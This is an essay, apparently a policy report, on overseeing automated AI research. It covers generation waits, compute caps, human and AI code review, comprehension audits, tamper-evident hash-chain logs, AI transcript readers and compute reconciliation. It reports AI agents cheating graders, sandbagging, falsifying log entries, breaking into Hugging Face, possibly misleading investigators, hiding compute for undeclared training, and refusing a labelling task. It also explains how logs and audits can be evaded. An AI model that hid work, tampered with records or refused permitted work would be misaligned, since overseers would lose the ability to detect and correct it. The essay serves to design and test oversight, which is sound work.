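With a modest speedup, the wait adds 20 or 30 days to the time between generations. With a fivefold speedup, it triples or quadruples that time. If every new model were much stronger than the last, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most about four.

A developer could avoid the wait by releasing several slightly stronger models instead of one much stronger model, so the rule should compare each model with the last one that completed a wait. A fixed wait also does not ensure that the developer uses the time for testing. Sixty days would be enough for the comparison tests and a trial with limited access, but a company could use them to prepare a queue of experiments for the new model instead. A better rule would set a minimum wait and extend it until the tests are complete and the approvers have signed.

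A more serious objection is that the new model may be the best tool for finding its own faults or improving security. An exemption for safety research would help, but much of that research also makes models more capable, so someone outside the research teams would have to decide what qualifies.

A developer that waits alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Ginns and colleagues reject a full moratorium for a similar reason, because it would require agreement from every leading developer and a way to verify compliance. A wait requires less but has the same weakness. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* finds that no safety standards exist for AI systems engineered by other AI systems, but opposes imposing any for now because it is sceptical that policymakers could design them well.

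Others consider a wait too weak. In September, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately (*We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, 2026). In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that a leading company that wants a slowdown should bar itself from using its best model for frontier research, while letting everyone else use it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard doesn't favour a slowdown, and was mainly worried about one company gaining too much power. His proposal would remove the leader's private advantage, but a rival could use the model for its own research and might soon take the lead.

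### Limits on computing power for research

A company or government could instead limit the computing power available for experiments. Clymer and colleagues list such limits among the tools for preventing misuse, but a cap can also slow progress overall. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed of research into better methods is proportional to the square root of their product. With ten times the labour and the same computing power, research would go about 3.2 times as fast. To hold it to twice the old speed, the cap would have to cut computing power for experiments to 40% of its former level.

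That calculation would be too optimistic if AI could choose experiments well enough to need fewer of them. A cap also becomes less restrictive over time, because better methods get more out of the same machines. And a company could label an experiment as a customer service, since both can run on the same hardware. An auditor would therefore have to see how the company used all its computing power, including the part it sells.

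## Reviewing more work than people can read

The rules for code, training runs and new models all depend on people who understand what they approve. When AI writes faster than those people can read, they can keep up only by reading less of each change. The company's records wouldn't show the difference, because every protected change would still have two names and two signatures. Such shallow review is probably the main practical threat to a review standard, because it can happen without a hostile AI or anyone breaking a rule.

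Some researchers say that people already read little of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." A pseudonymous colleague recalled that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

### How review changed in open-source projects

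AI companies don't publish figures on how well their staff understand AI-written code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public code and review comments from 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged change requests. For each request, they recorded whether a person other than the author had reviewed it within eight weeks, and how many comments people had attached to particular lines.

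By the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024, and 17% of change requests carried some trace of AI use, such as an automatic credit line. The true share must be higher, since many tools leave no trace.

| Who submitted the change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
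|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no trace of AI | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, trace of AI | None found | 71% | None found | 1.4 |
| Very busy accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Forty-two accounts count as very busy, meaning they merged at least 300 change requests in one of the quarters studied. Their share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues identified them by volume alone, so nobody knows how much of their work AI wrote. In repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed about 40% of these accounts' changes, so part of the collapse in human review comes from newer projects.

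For ordinary accounts, people still review most changes but leave far fewer comments per line. The monthly totals suggest that this is mostly because changes have become longer. Among reviewed changes with no trace of AI, the average length grew from about 370 lines in March 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, while the average number of comments per change fell from 1.4 to 1.1.

Reviewers may be paying less attention, but the falling comment rate has other possible explanations. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers have good reason to skip. Cleaner code needs fewer comments, and an AI reviewer may have pointed out the small mistakes first. The lower review rate for AI-assisted changes disappears when projects are weighted by their number of active contributors instead of their volume of changes, so a few busy projects may account for it. Bodkin and colleagues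 call the falling comment rate "suggestive" of reduced attention, which seems right.

At the invented company, two approvers each spend half an hour reviewing every protected change. If those changes averaged 600 lines, each approver would have to read 20 lines a minute. A person can follow simple code at that speed but probably can't check a grader.

### What AI assistance does to the people who review

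Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who are constantly asked for approval stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure doesn't show how many approvals were careless, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. It also covers single actions, not reviews of finished code. People can also approve more without watching less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often when something seems unusual.

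An attentive approver must also be able to recognise faults, and relying on AI may weaken that ability. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. All regularly used the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a package of code for running several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two exercises using Trio, then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

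Programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who hadn't, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned by fixing their own mistakes. The median participant in that group made three, compared with one in the AI group.

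Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in six ways:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
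| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The comparison between groups doesn't establish that a few follow-up questions, which take less than five minutes, restore understanding. The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so the ones who asked questions may have been more curious to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also treats this comparison as only descriptive, but says the experiment establishes that AI use lowered average scores.

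The experiment also tested people learning a new tool in about an hour, not experts reviewing familiar code. Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant and expect agents to harm learning more, because agents require even less participation. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents do improve productivity but harm understanding.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, links incomplete checking with a loss of comprehension and finds that experience doesn't reliably make people good at AI-assisted work. It also identifies shared team conventions as another way to gain understanding. For example, if every grader in a codebase has the same structure, a reviewer can quickly find the unusual part of a new one. A company could therefore make review easier by requiring its agents to follow such conventions in protected components.

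### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum abilities people must retain for their oversight to be meaningful. A person must be able to find errors in a plausible-looking result, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop or go to someone else. Strength in one of these abilities doesn't make up for weakness in another.

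The threshold requires a programmer to know what the code assumes, what must always be true when it runs, and how it can fail, but not to remember the exact wording of commands. The first version of the invented company's change to its grader gave full marks to programs that stalled. An approver above the threshold would know that an unfinished program must never get full marks, could work out how the new code broke that rule, and would refuse to approve the change without a comparison of the marks.

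Lin and colleagues recommend testing this without AI assistance. An examiner might plant a bug and ask the person to diagnose it, or ask what caused a past incident. Handing every bug back to the AI is one sign that a team has fallen below the threshold.

They expect oversight to fail suddenly, because AI masks people's loss of understanding until something unusual happens. They also think more accurate AI wouldn't solve the problem, since people would get even less practice at finding errors. This is plausible, but their paper is an argument and doesn't measure where the threshold lies or whether the decline is sudden.

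Their warning about box-ticking is easier to act on. People give formulaic answers to questions they see too often, and work around checks that take too much time. If the invented company made each approver write a paragraph about every protected change, it would soon have hundreds of similar paragraphs. Asking harder questions about only a few changes would probably reveal more.

### What AI reviewers can and cannot do

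An AI reviewer can check hundreds of changes without getting tired. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system that the company runs on nearly every change request. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The share of change requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the system. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login checks. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

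The average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. At those prices, the invented company could have all 20,000 of its changes reviewed for $300,000 to $500,000 a quarter. The same work would take about 38 people. The AI can also review a change again whenever its author edits it, or recheck old code when someone discovers a new kind of fault.

The number of faults such a reviewer misses is harder to estimate. Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but that figure measures only false alarms, and it understates them when engineers ignore wrong findings without marking them.

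Anthropic reports that, in a review of past incidents on its public website, claude.ai, automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so the result is a good reason to add an AI reviewer. It is not evidence that the AI could replace the engineers, because the sample excludes the bugs they caught, and the AI might have missed many of those. The analysis also covers a website, where serious faults tend to become visible, while a fault in training code may leave no incident to study.

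Running more copies of the same AI reviewer doesn't help with its blind spots. If a model can't recognise 20% of the faults in a codebase, ten copies of it would still miss those faults. A different model might catch some of them, though its weaknesses may overlap with the first model's, as with AI monitors. An agent can also hide something by looking for code that reviewers like itself tend to accept.

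Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review can't substitute for human understanding until someone proves it is adequate. People also have to understand the code that controls and reviews AI before they can rely on it.

Others want to do without human inspection altogether. Bodkin and colleagues cite a research agenda by Lu and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, for fully automating AI research. They also cite Recursive, a startup that embraces recursive self-improvement and uses automated review to detect models that earn high scores by cheating. Lu and colleagues and Recursive both acknowledge that safety is still an open research problem. At Anthropic, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described steps toward having Claude start most agents, with hundreds or thousands running at once and people looking only at exceptions. In July 2026 Cherny wrote that the company was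 on step 3 and "pushing toward 4", the final step.

There is a reasonable argument for having AI review more of the work. If people mostly skim, requiring their approval slows the work and adds little protection. Anthropic reports that its automatic system for approving an agent's actions matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. For an ordinary change that anyone can undo, a good AI reviewer may well be enough.

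The argument is much weaker for protected components. An AI reviewer can check most code against its tests, but a change to a grader or a safety test alters the standard used to judge later work. If an AI also decides whether the new standard is right, there is no step where a person would notice a mistake. Bodkin and colleagues would keep people responsible until there is a strong safety case for doing otherwise.

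### How a comprehension audit works

A review standard that keeps people responsible needs a way to check whether they understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which are oral examinations similar to a thesis defence. Independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted work, who have to answer without help from AI. If nobody can explain an important part of the work, it stops until someone can.

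The unit of audit is a contribution, a meaningful piece of research or development that changes the organisation's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. It could be a new dataset, a change to the training recipe, or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution can be any size and may include hundreds of change requests or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, however much of it AI did. An engineer therefore can't escape the audit by splitting the work into small pieces or saying that the agent made the choices.

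The required depth of understanding depends on the subject:

| Depth | What it covers | What the team must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, the behaviour of the code, and the process followed | Explain it thoroughly, including the main choices and ways it can fail |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | Show good knowledge and appropriate care |
| Limited understanding | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

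The process has six stages:

1. Auditors learn the company's systems and methods, much as a new engineer would.
2. They follow code changes, experiments, computing use and upcoming approvals.
3. They choose contributions to examine within a fixed budget, some because of warning signs and some at random.
4. They prepare, question the team and grade its understanding.
5. The company corrects any gaps or appeals, while restrictions remain in force.
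6. Auditors and the company study the results across teams and revise the grading rules.

Auditors might notice warning signs in agent transcripts, such as engineers giving vaguer instructions than before, rarely questioning what an agent did, or spending less time inspecting its output. These signs help auditors choose what to examine, but they don't prove that anyone lacks understanding. Random selection matters because a team can look healthy on every measure and still have problems. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would almost certainly find at least one of them.

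The team doesn't know about the audit while the auditors prepare. If the auditors decide an examination isn't needed, they write a short report explaining why, which counts as neither a pass nor a failure. Otherwise, they give the team too little notice to learn the material from scratch. The company proposes who will attend, and the auditors can add anyone who had a significant role.

The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the contribution. The auditors repeat each answer in their own words to avoid misunderstandings, and allow for nerves, disabilities and differences in fluency.

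Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the questioning with a fictional team whose software tries many training settings and automatically passes the best resulting model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team lead explains the design well and says the ranking excludes runs that stop early. The auditor asks to see where that happens. A colleague opens the code and finds that the software instead fills in each missing score with the median score of the completed runs.

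The mistake could easily get the wrong model promoted. Suppose the ranking averages three scores, and a run crashes after scoring 0.9 on the first. If the missing scores are filled in with medians of 0.7 and 0.8, the crashed run averages 0.8. A completed run with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 averages about 0.77 and ranks lower. The team fails because it doesn't know whether anything like this has happened.

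In a second fictional case, an engineer saw a test score swing by six points, listed three possible causes, reran the test and reported the new result without finding out which cause was right. This was poor science, and the auditors recommend changes, but they pass the case because the engineer knew what had happened and what remained unexplained. The auditors grade understanding, so honest teams have less reason to hide a bad decision.

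### Grades, halts and appeals

| Result | When auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | For every important aspect, at least one person can answer adequately | Work continues, perhaps with optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The gap is in a noncritical area, or an expert has left | A manager must close the gap by a deadline, and auditors check |
| Failure | There is one critical gap, or a pattern of gaps in an important part | Development of the contribution stops, along with any release that depends on it |
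| Unable to assess | The meeting doesn't take place in time | The same restrictions apply until it does |

A halt also covers use inside the company. A senior executive becomes responsible for correcting the problem, and work resumes once the auditors verify the correction in a follow-up meeting.

A unit with repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases and adopt further safeguards. If failures are widespread, the company must revise its safety framework.

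A team that disagrees with the result can appeal to an audit review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight group. The board can order a new audit, but it should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, since a second examination gives the team more time to study. Restrictions stay in place during the appeal, but the company's own research leaders enforce them. The auditors can only monitor whether they do, which could be a serious weakness in a dispute just before a major release.

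The audits also test the team as a whole, which is sensible because nobody knows everything about a large project. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) defines collective understanding by four conditions: members know different parts of the project, they can find and combine that knowledge, they examine disagreements, and the team keeps this ability when people leave. Storing an answer in a repository isn't enough if nobody can find and use it.

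But a strong team can pass a comprehension audit even if one of its approvers was careless. At the invented company, one person approved the faulty grader without opening the comparison of marks, and a colleague caught the fault the next day. The two would pass if they were audited together. A standard that requires two informed approvals should therefore extend the proposal by having the auditor also question each approver alone for a few minutes about the version that person signed.

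### Objections to the audits

Under the limited tier, a team has to explain what data it used, what its grader rewards and how its code handles a crash. Engineers could answer such questions about their own work before AI wrote any of it. The team doesn't have to explain why a model developed a certain habit, which critics could call an impossible demand because nobody fully understands how a modern AI model works.

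The labor that audits require is a more practical concern. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting training the auditors and arranging their access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. The company's share is small, but auditors need expertise that few people have, and most of those people already work for AI developers.

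Teams might also cram or cheat. Short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and the ban on AI-generated answers all make this harder, and Bodkin and colleagues hope that protection from punishment will make it less tempting. But in the first of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% still did after explicit warnings. The researchers could confirm that people had complied only after switching to another recruitment platform and recording screens. An auditor who questions a team by video would need similar precautions.

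The examination is supposed to establish what people understood when they did the work, but people forget. An engineer who understood a dataset in March may struggle to explain it in June, while one who first studied it the night before may do well. Notes and decisions recorded at the time help distinguish the two, so a team that keeps poor records will find it harder to show that it understood the work.

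Another objection is that the audits could make scapegoats of engineers. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they had little control over. Bodkin and colleagues reply that engineers are supposed to control what they build, that responsibility falls on the whole team, and that companies must not use the audit results in discipline or performance reviews. Still, everyone will know whose answer stopped a release. Lin and colleagues offer a better principle for such cases, that responsibility should move to whoever designed a job in which understanding was impossible. If a manager gives one engineer forty agents and a week, the manager should answer for the result.

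Competition may be the hardest problem. A company that halts work while its rivals continue has a strong reason to shorten the audits or grade more leniently. Bodkin and colleagues point out that companies also benefit from knowing what they are building, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let in independent evaluators. Neither agreement covers testing what staff understand. Independent auditors and published results would make it harder to weaken the audits unnoticed, but Bodkin and colleagues think binding rules for all competing companies would offer the strongest protection.

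### The missing pilot

No company appears to have piloted comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial at a leading company, with two full-time outside auditors and 22 audits. A bad result would not oblige the company to halt anything. The trial would measure the cost, how often meetings take place on time, and whether auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time.

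That level of agreement is less demanding than it sounds. Two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree on about 90% of them without learning anything about the team. The trial should therefore report how often the auditors agree on the gaps as well as on the passes.

Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that if the trial finds few gaps, nobody will know whether the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy. One remedy would be to also test people known to lack the knowledge, such as volunteers who took over a component the day before. If they pass too, the examination is too easy.

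### Dividing the work

Until there is better evidence, a company should give each kind of reviewer the work it does best. The invented company could divide a quarter's work as follows, though the number of examinations and the size of the random sample are judgement calls.

| Who or what checks | What they check | Main purpose | Approximate cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | All 20,000 changes | Run tests and block edits that break a fixed rule | Little once in place |
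| AI reviewers | All 20,000 changes | Find bugs and point people to the risky parts | $300,000 to $500,000 |
| Human reviewers | All 400 protected changes, the elevated ones and 200 random ordinary ones | Decide whether a change should happen at all | 400 hours for the protected changes, plus the rest |
| Oral examiners | Ten contributions | Find out whether people understood what they approved | 450 auditor hours and 70 staff hours |

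Automated checks should handle everything that a fixed rule can settle, because ordinary software applies a rule the same way every time. An AI reviewer comes next and can send any change back, but can't approve a protected one. For protected changes, it should run on a different model from the one that wrote the code. The 200 ordinary changes that people read in full are mainly for measuring how often the AI reviewer misses serious faults. If people find serious faults in 10 of them after the AI has finished, around 5% of all ordinary changes probably contain serious faults that the AI missed.

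Lin and colleagues recommend asking people to state their intentions and assumptions before they see an AI's answer. Someone approving a protected change could likewise write one sentence on what the change does and one on how it might go wrong before opening the AI's review. A person who reads the AI's verdict first is likely to look for reasons to agree with it. The company could require these sentences only for changes that are new in kind or unusually risky, so that writing them doesn't become a formality.

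Finally, the company has to limit how much work reaches its approvers. If agents produce more protected changes than the approvers have time to review, the rest should wait in a queue. The company can train more approvers, ask for smaller changes or decide that some of the work isn't worth doing. Agents will keep adding to the queue, so the repository should also cap the number of protected changes each team can have waiting for review.

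## Keeping records an auditor can trust

An auditor who arrives in June to examine a change from March has to rely on whatever the company recorded at the time. If the record is missing, or an agent could have edited it, the auditor can't tell a carefully reviewed change from one that nobody read. A review standard should therefore specify what the company records, which software writes each record, how long the company keeps it and who else holds a copy.

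### What to record and for how long

The invented company could keep the following records. The periods are judgement calls.

| Record | What it must contain | What writes it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes and approvals | Every version, author, approver and test result | The repository | Permanently |
| Agent transcripts | Instructions, output and actions, each with a time | The software that passes messages between the model and its tools | Five years for work on protected components, one year for the rest |
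| Training configurations | Code version, settings, starting weights and graders | The program that launches training jobs | Permanently |
| Data versions | An exact identifier for each dataset and for the program that produced it | The data store | Permanently, and the data itself while any model trained on it is in use |
| Permissions | Who gave which person or agent access to what, and until when | The access system | Permanently |
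| Compute use | The chips, hours, owner and purpose of every job | The scheduler | Five years |

Approvals and settings take up little space, so the company has no good reason to delete them. Transcripts are much larger and reveal more about the staff who work with the agents, but a year would be too soon to delete those covering protected components. The company trains three models a year, so a fault found after twelve months may have passed through three generations.

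The company should also keep an encrypted archive of the weights of every model it has used. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and search their training data. Investigators can't do this if the company has deleted the models and data.

A department outside the research teams should run the main storage and let other systems add entries but not change them. Someone outside the company should hold a second copy of the most important records, or at least the means to detect changes to them.

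In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. This target is public but not binding, and Anthropic says its goals may change. In October 2026 it retired a goal that included checking samples of its training data, saying it wanted more time to consider which goals are most effective. It no longer runs those checks routinely, because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

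### Why an agent must not write its own log

An agent's summary of its work can help a reviewer, but a mistaken or dishonest agent may leave out the part that matters. The system under observation must therefore not write its own log or be able to change it. The gateway that Ginns and colleagues propose meets this condition because it both carries out and records each action.

Ordinary logging software may not be independent enough if it runs on a machine that the agent can alter. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents could compromise a company's servers so subtly that developers don't know what code is running. They compare this to Stuxnet, malicious software that hid its code from Iranian scientists. For protected components, the company should keep two records of each action, made on different machines, such as the agent's transcript and the log of the server that received the command.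 To hide an action, an agent would then have to falsify both records in the same way.

Records should also show which model produced a given piece of text. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether output came from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all the text that passes between its internal systems and its models. The signatures have exposed one rare and harmless fault.

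### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Comparing hashes can show whether two program files are identical. In a hash chain, software calculates each log entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes every later hash.

Suppose three entries each record the chip-hours used by one job (one chip running for one hour uses one chip-hour). The hash chain starts from 100, and each new hash is the last three digits of the sum of the new entry's number and 7 times the previous hash.

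| Entry | Chip-hours | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 100 × 7 + 412 = 1,112 | 112 |
| 2 | 950 | 112 × 7 + 950 = 1,734 | 734 |
| 3 | 275 | 734 × 7 + 275 = 5,413 | 413 |

That evening, the company sends the last hash, 413, to its auditor. A month later, someone changes the second entry from 950 to 150 to hide a large job. The second hash should now be 934, so the stored 734 exposes the change. If the person also replaces that hash, the third hash should be 813. Someone who controls the log can recalculate every hash in it, but can't change the 413 that the auditor already has.

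This toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing 950 to 1,950 leaves the last three digits the same and nobody would notice. A real hash function such as SHA-256 produces a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same code.

The chain proves only that nobody has altered the log since the auditor received the last hash. The entries themselves may be wrong. If the second job used 9,500 chip-hours and the scheduler wrote 950, the chain would preserve the wrong number. The log may also be incomplete, because a job that nobody recorded leaves no gap between the entries before and after it.

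Some of these weaknesses have simple remedies. Sending a hash every hour instead of every evening leaves less time to rewrite recent entries. The logging software can also write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, so an auditor can see when it was off. The auditor still needs another source of evidence to find a false or missing entry.

### Whether anyone can read the records

Complete records are of little use if nobody can read them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) is a good test of this. It covers an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

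OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, someone reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to finish them. The investigators also received 1.2 million entries from a message store, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

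Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. OpenAI twice raised the usage limit, from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. The analysis took about $400,000 worth of AI usage, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. If each of the invented company's 400 protected changes had one such transcript, equally close reading would cost about $120,000 a quarter, although most transcripts would presumably be shorter.

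The AI readers made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers often accepted the point of view of the agent they were studying, so their summaries may have been too charitable. They also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check.

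METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run some of the agents involved in the incident, deliberately misled the investigators. METR thinks a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but says the investigation would not have been feasible in six days without AI.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated those times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. METR estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. All the ones it found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out tampering that was better hidden.

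To find out how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message store. An auditor can check a company's logs the same way, by starting from events that another system recorded and looking for the matching log entries, because starting from the log itself would never reveal a missing entry.

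The first batch of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first batch. A company that chooses which records to hand over can distort an investigation without meaning to, so it should also record how it chose them.

### How often AI readers catch misbehaviour

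Nobody knew the right answers in advance in METR's investigation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI readers on transcripts that people had already labelled, taken from a METR collection of agents attempting test tasks. Some agents had cheated to get a higher score, and others had hidden what they could do (sandbagging).

When the readers were set to raise false alarms on 5% of the innocent transcripts, the best caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told the models to fail and then removed those instructions from the models' recorded reasoning. Two recent Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the labelling. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have prevented the refusals, but they kept the original labelling instructions so that they could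 compare results.

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain sandbagging. The AI reader would flag 80 of those and 495 transcripts without sandbagging. People would have to read all 575 flagged transcripts to find the 80, and they would miss the other 20.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable where auditors must catch nearly every case. This seems right for common misbehaviour, but estimates of rare misbehaviour depend heavily on knowing the false-alarm rate. Suppose an auditor believes that a reader flags 80% of guilty transcripts and 5% of innocent ones, and the reader flags 575 transcripts out of 10,000. The auditor would expect 500 flags if every transcript were innocent, and each guilty transcript adds an average of 0.75, so the 75 extra flags imply 100 guilty transcripts. But if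 the true false-alarm rate were 6%, the same 100 guilty transcripts would produce 674 flags, and the auditor would wrongly estimate 232.

An auditor can avoid that error by having people check a random sample of the flagged transcripts. Having them check a sample of the unflagged ones would give some idea of what the reader model misses. Hall and Thompson are starting to study whether a model can fairly judge another model from the same company. Until they have results, an auditor should use a reader model from a different developer wherever the company allows it.

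### Looking for work that nobody declared

An agent or employee who wants to hide a training run can leave it out of the log, but the run still needs chips. An auditor can look for undeclared work by comparing the computing power a company had with the amount its records account for. Accountants call this a reconciliation.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to keep such records. The company logs every job, including work for customers, with its owner, chip type, running time and data. It also links each research job to the agent that started it and to any agents or jobs it started. The company then converts different kinds of chips to a common unit, estimates how much capacity stood idle and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor checks the totals. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it divides its computing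 power.

Suppose the invented company has 100,000 identical chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over a 90-day quarter, the chips provide 216 million chip-hours.

| Use of the chips | Chip-hours | Operations this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 216 million | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Declared jobs | 198 million | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Idle or in maintenance | 12 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
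| Unexplained | 6 million | 9 × 10²⁴ |

The last figure is 6 million hours times 3,600 seconds per hour times 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The gap is only 2.8% of the total, but it equals almost 2,800 chips running all quarter.

The gap in the records could hide a substantial model. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gap is less than a tenth of that, but 10²⁶ is an upper limit and includes reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic also said many of the models had used "considerably less".

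The gap is also close to a proposed legal threshold. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) recommends rules for large developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. If the invented company's chips were 16% faster than assumed, the unexplained hours would be enough to train a model above that threshold. Chips work faster when they use less precise numbers, so the auditor needs to know what precision a job could have used.

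An agent hiding its work could use the missing hours to retrain an existing model, as Irregular's agent did, which usually takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. It could also run about 9,000 experiments of 10²¹ operations each. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes progress in AI software as the result of trying many ideas and seeing which ones work, so many small experiments could matter as much as one large run. They would reveal only so much, though, because many new methods have little or no benefit at small scale and become valuable only in large training runs, as *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) notes.

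BackslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous abilities require, and notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. For a company's own auditor, the disclosure mainly means that small gaps deserve attention.

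A fixed percentage is therefore a poor limit on unexplained use. Dean and Larsen think a thorough audit could keep the error to around 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That would allow 1.9 × 10²⁵ unexplained operations at the invented company, and far more at a larger one. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that paid for similar chips at $3 an hour, a 2.8% gap would allow about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than most Claude models released in 2026 needed. The standard should set the limit as a number of operations and require the company to explain anything above it.

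Most gaps probably have ordinary causes, such as crashed jobs or mismatched clocks. The pattern of missing hours helps distinguish these from hidden work. If every data centre is missing 2% or 3% of its hours every week, poor measurement is a likely cause. If 8,300 chips in one building account for the whole gap over 30 days, someone probably used them for unrecorded work.

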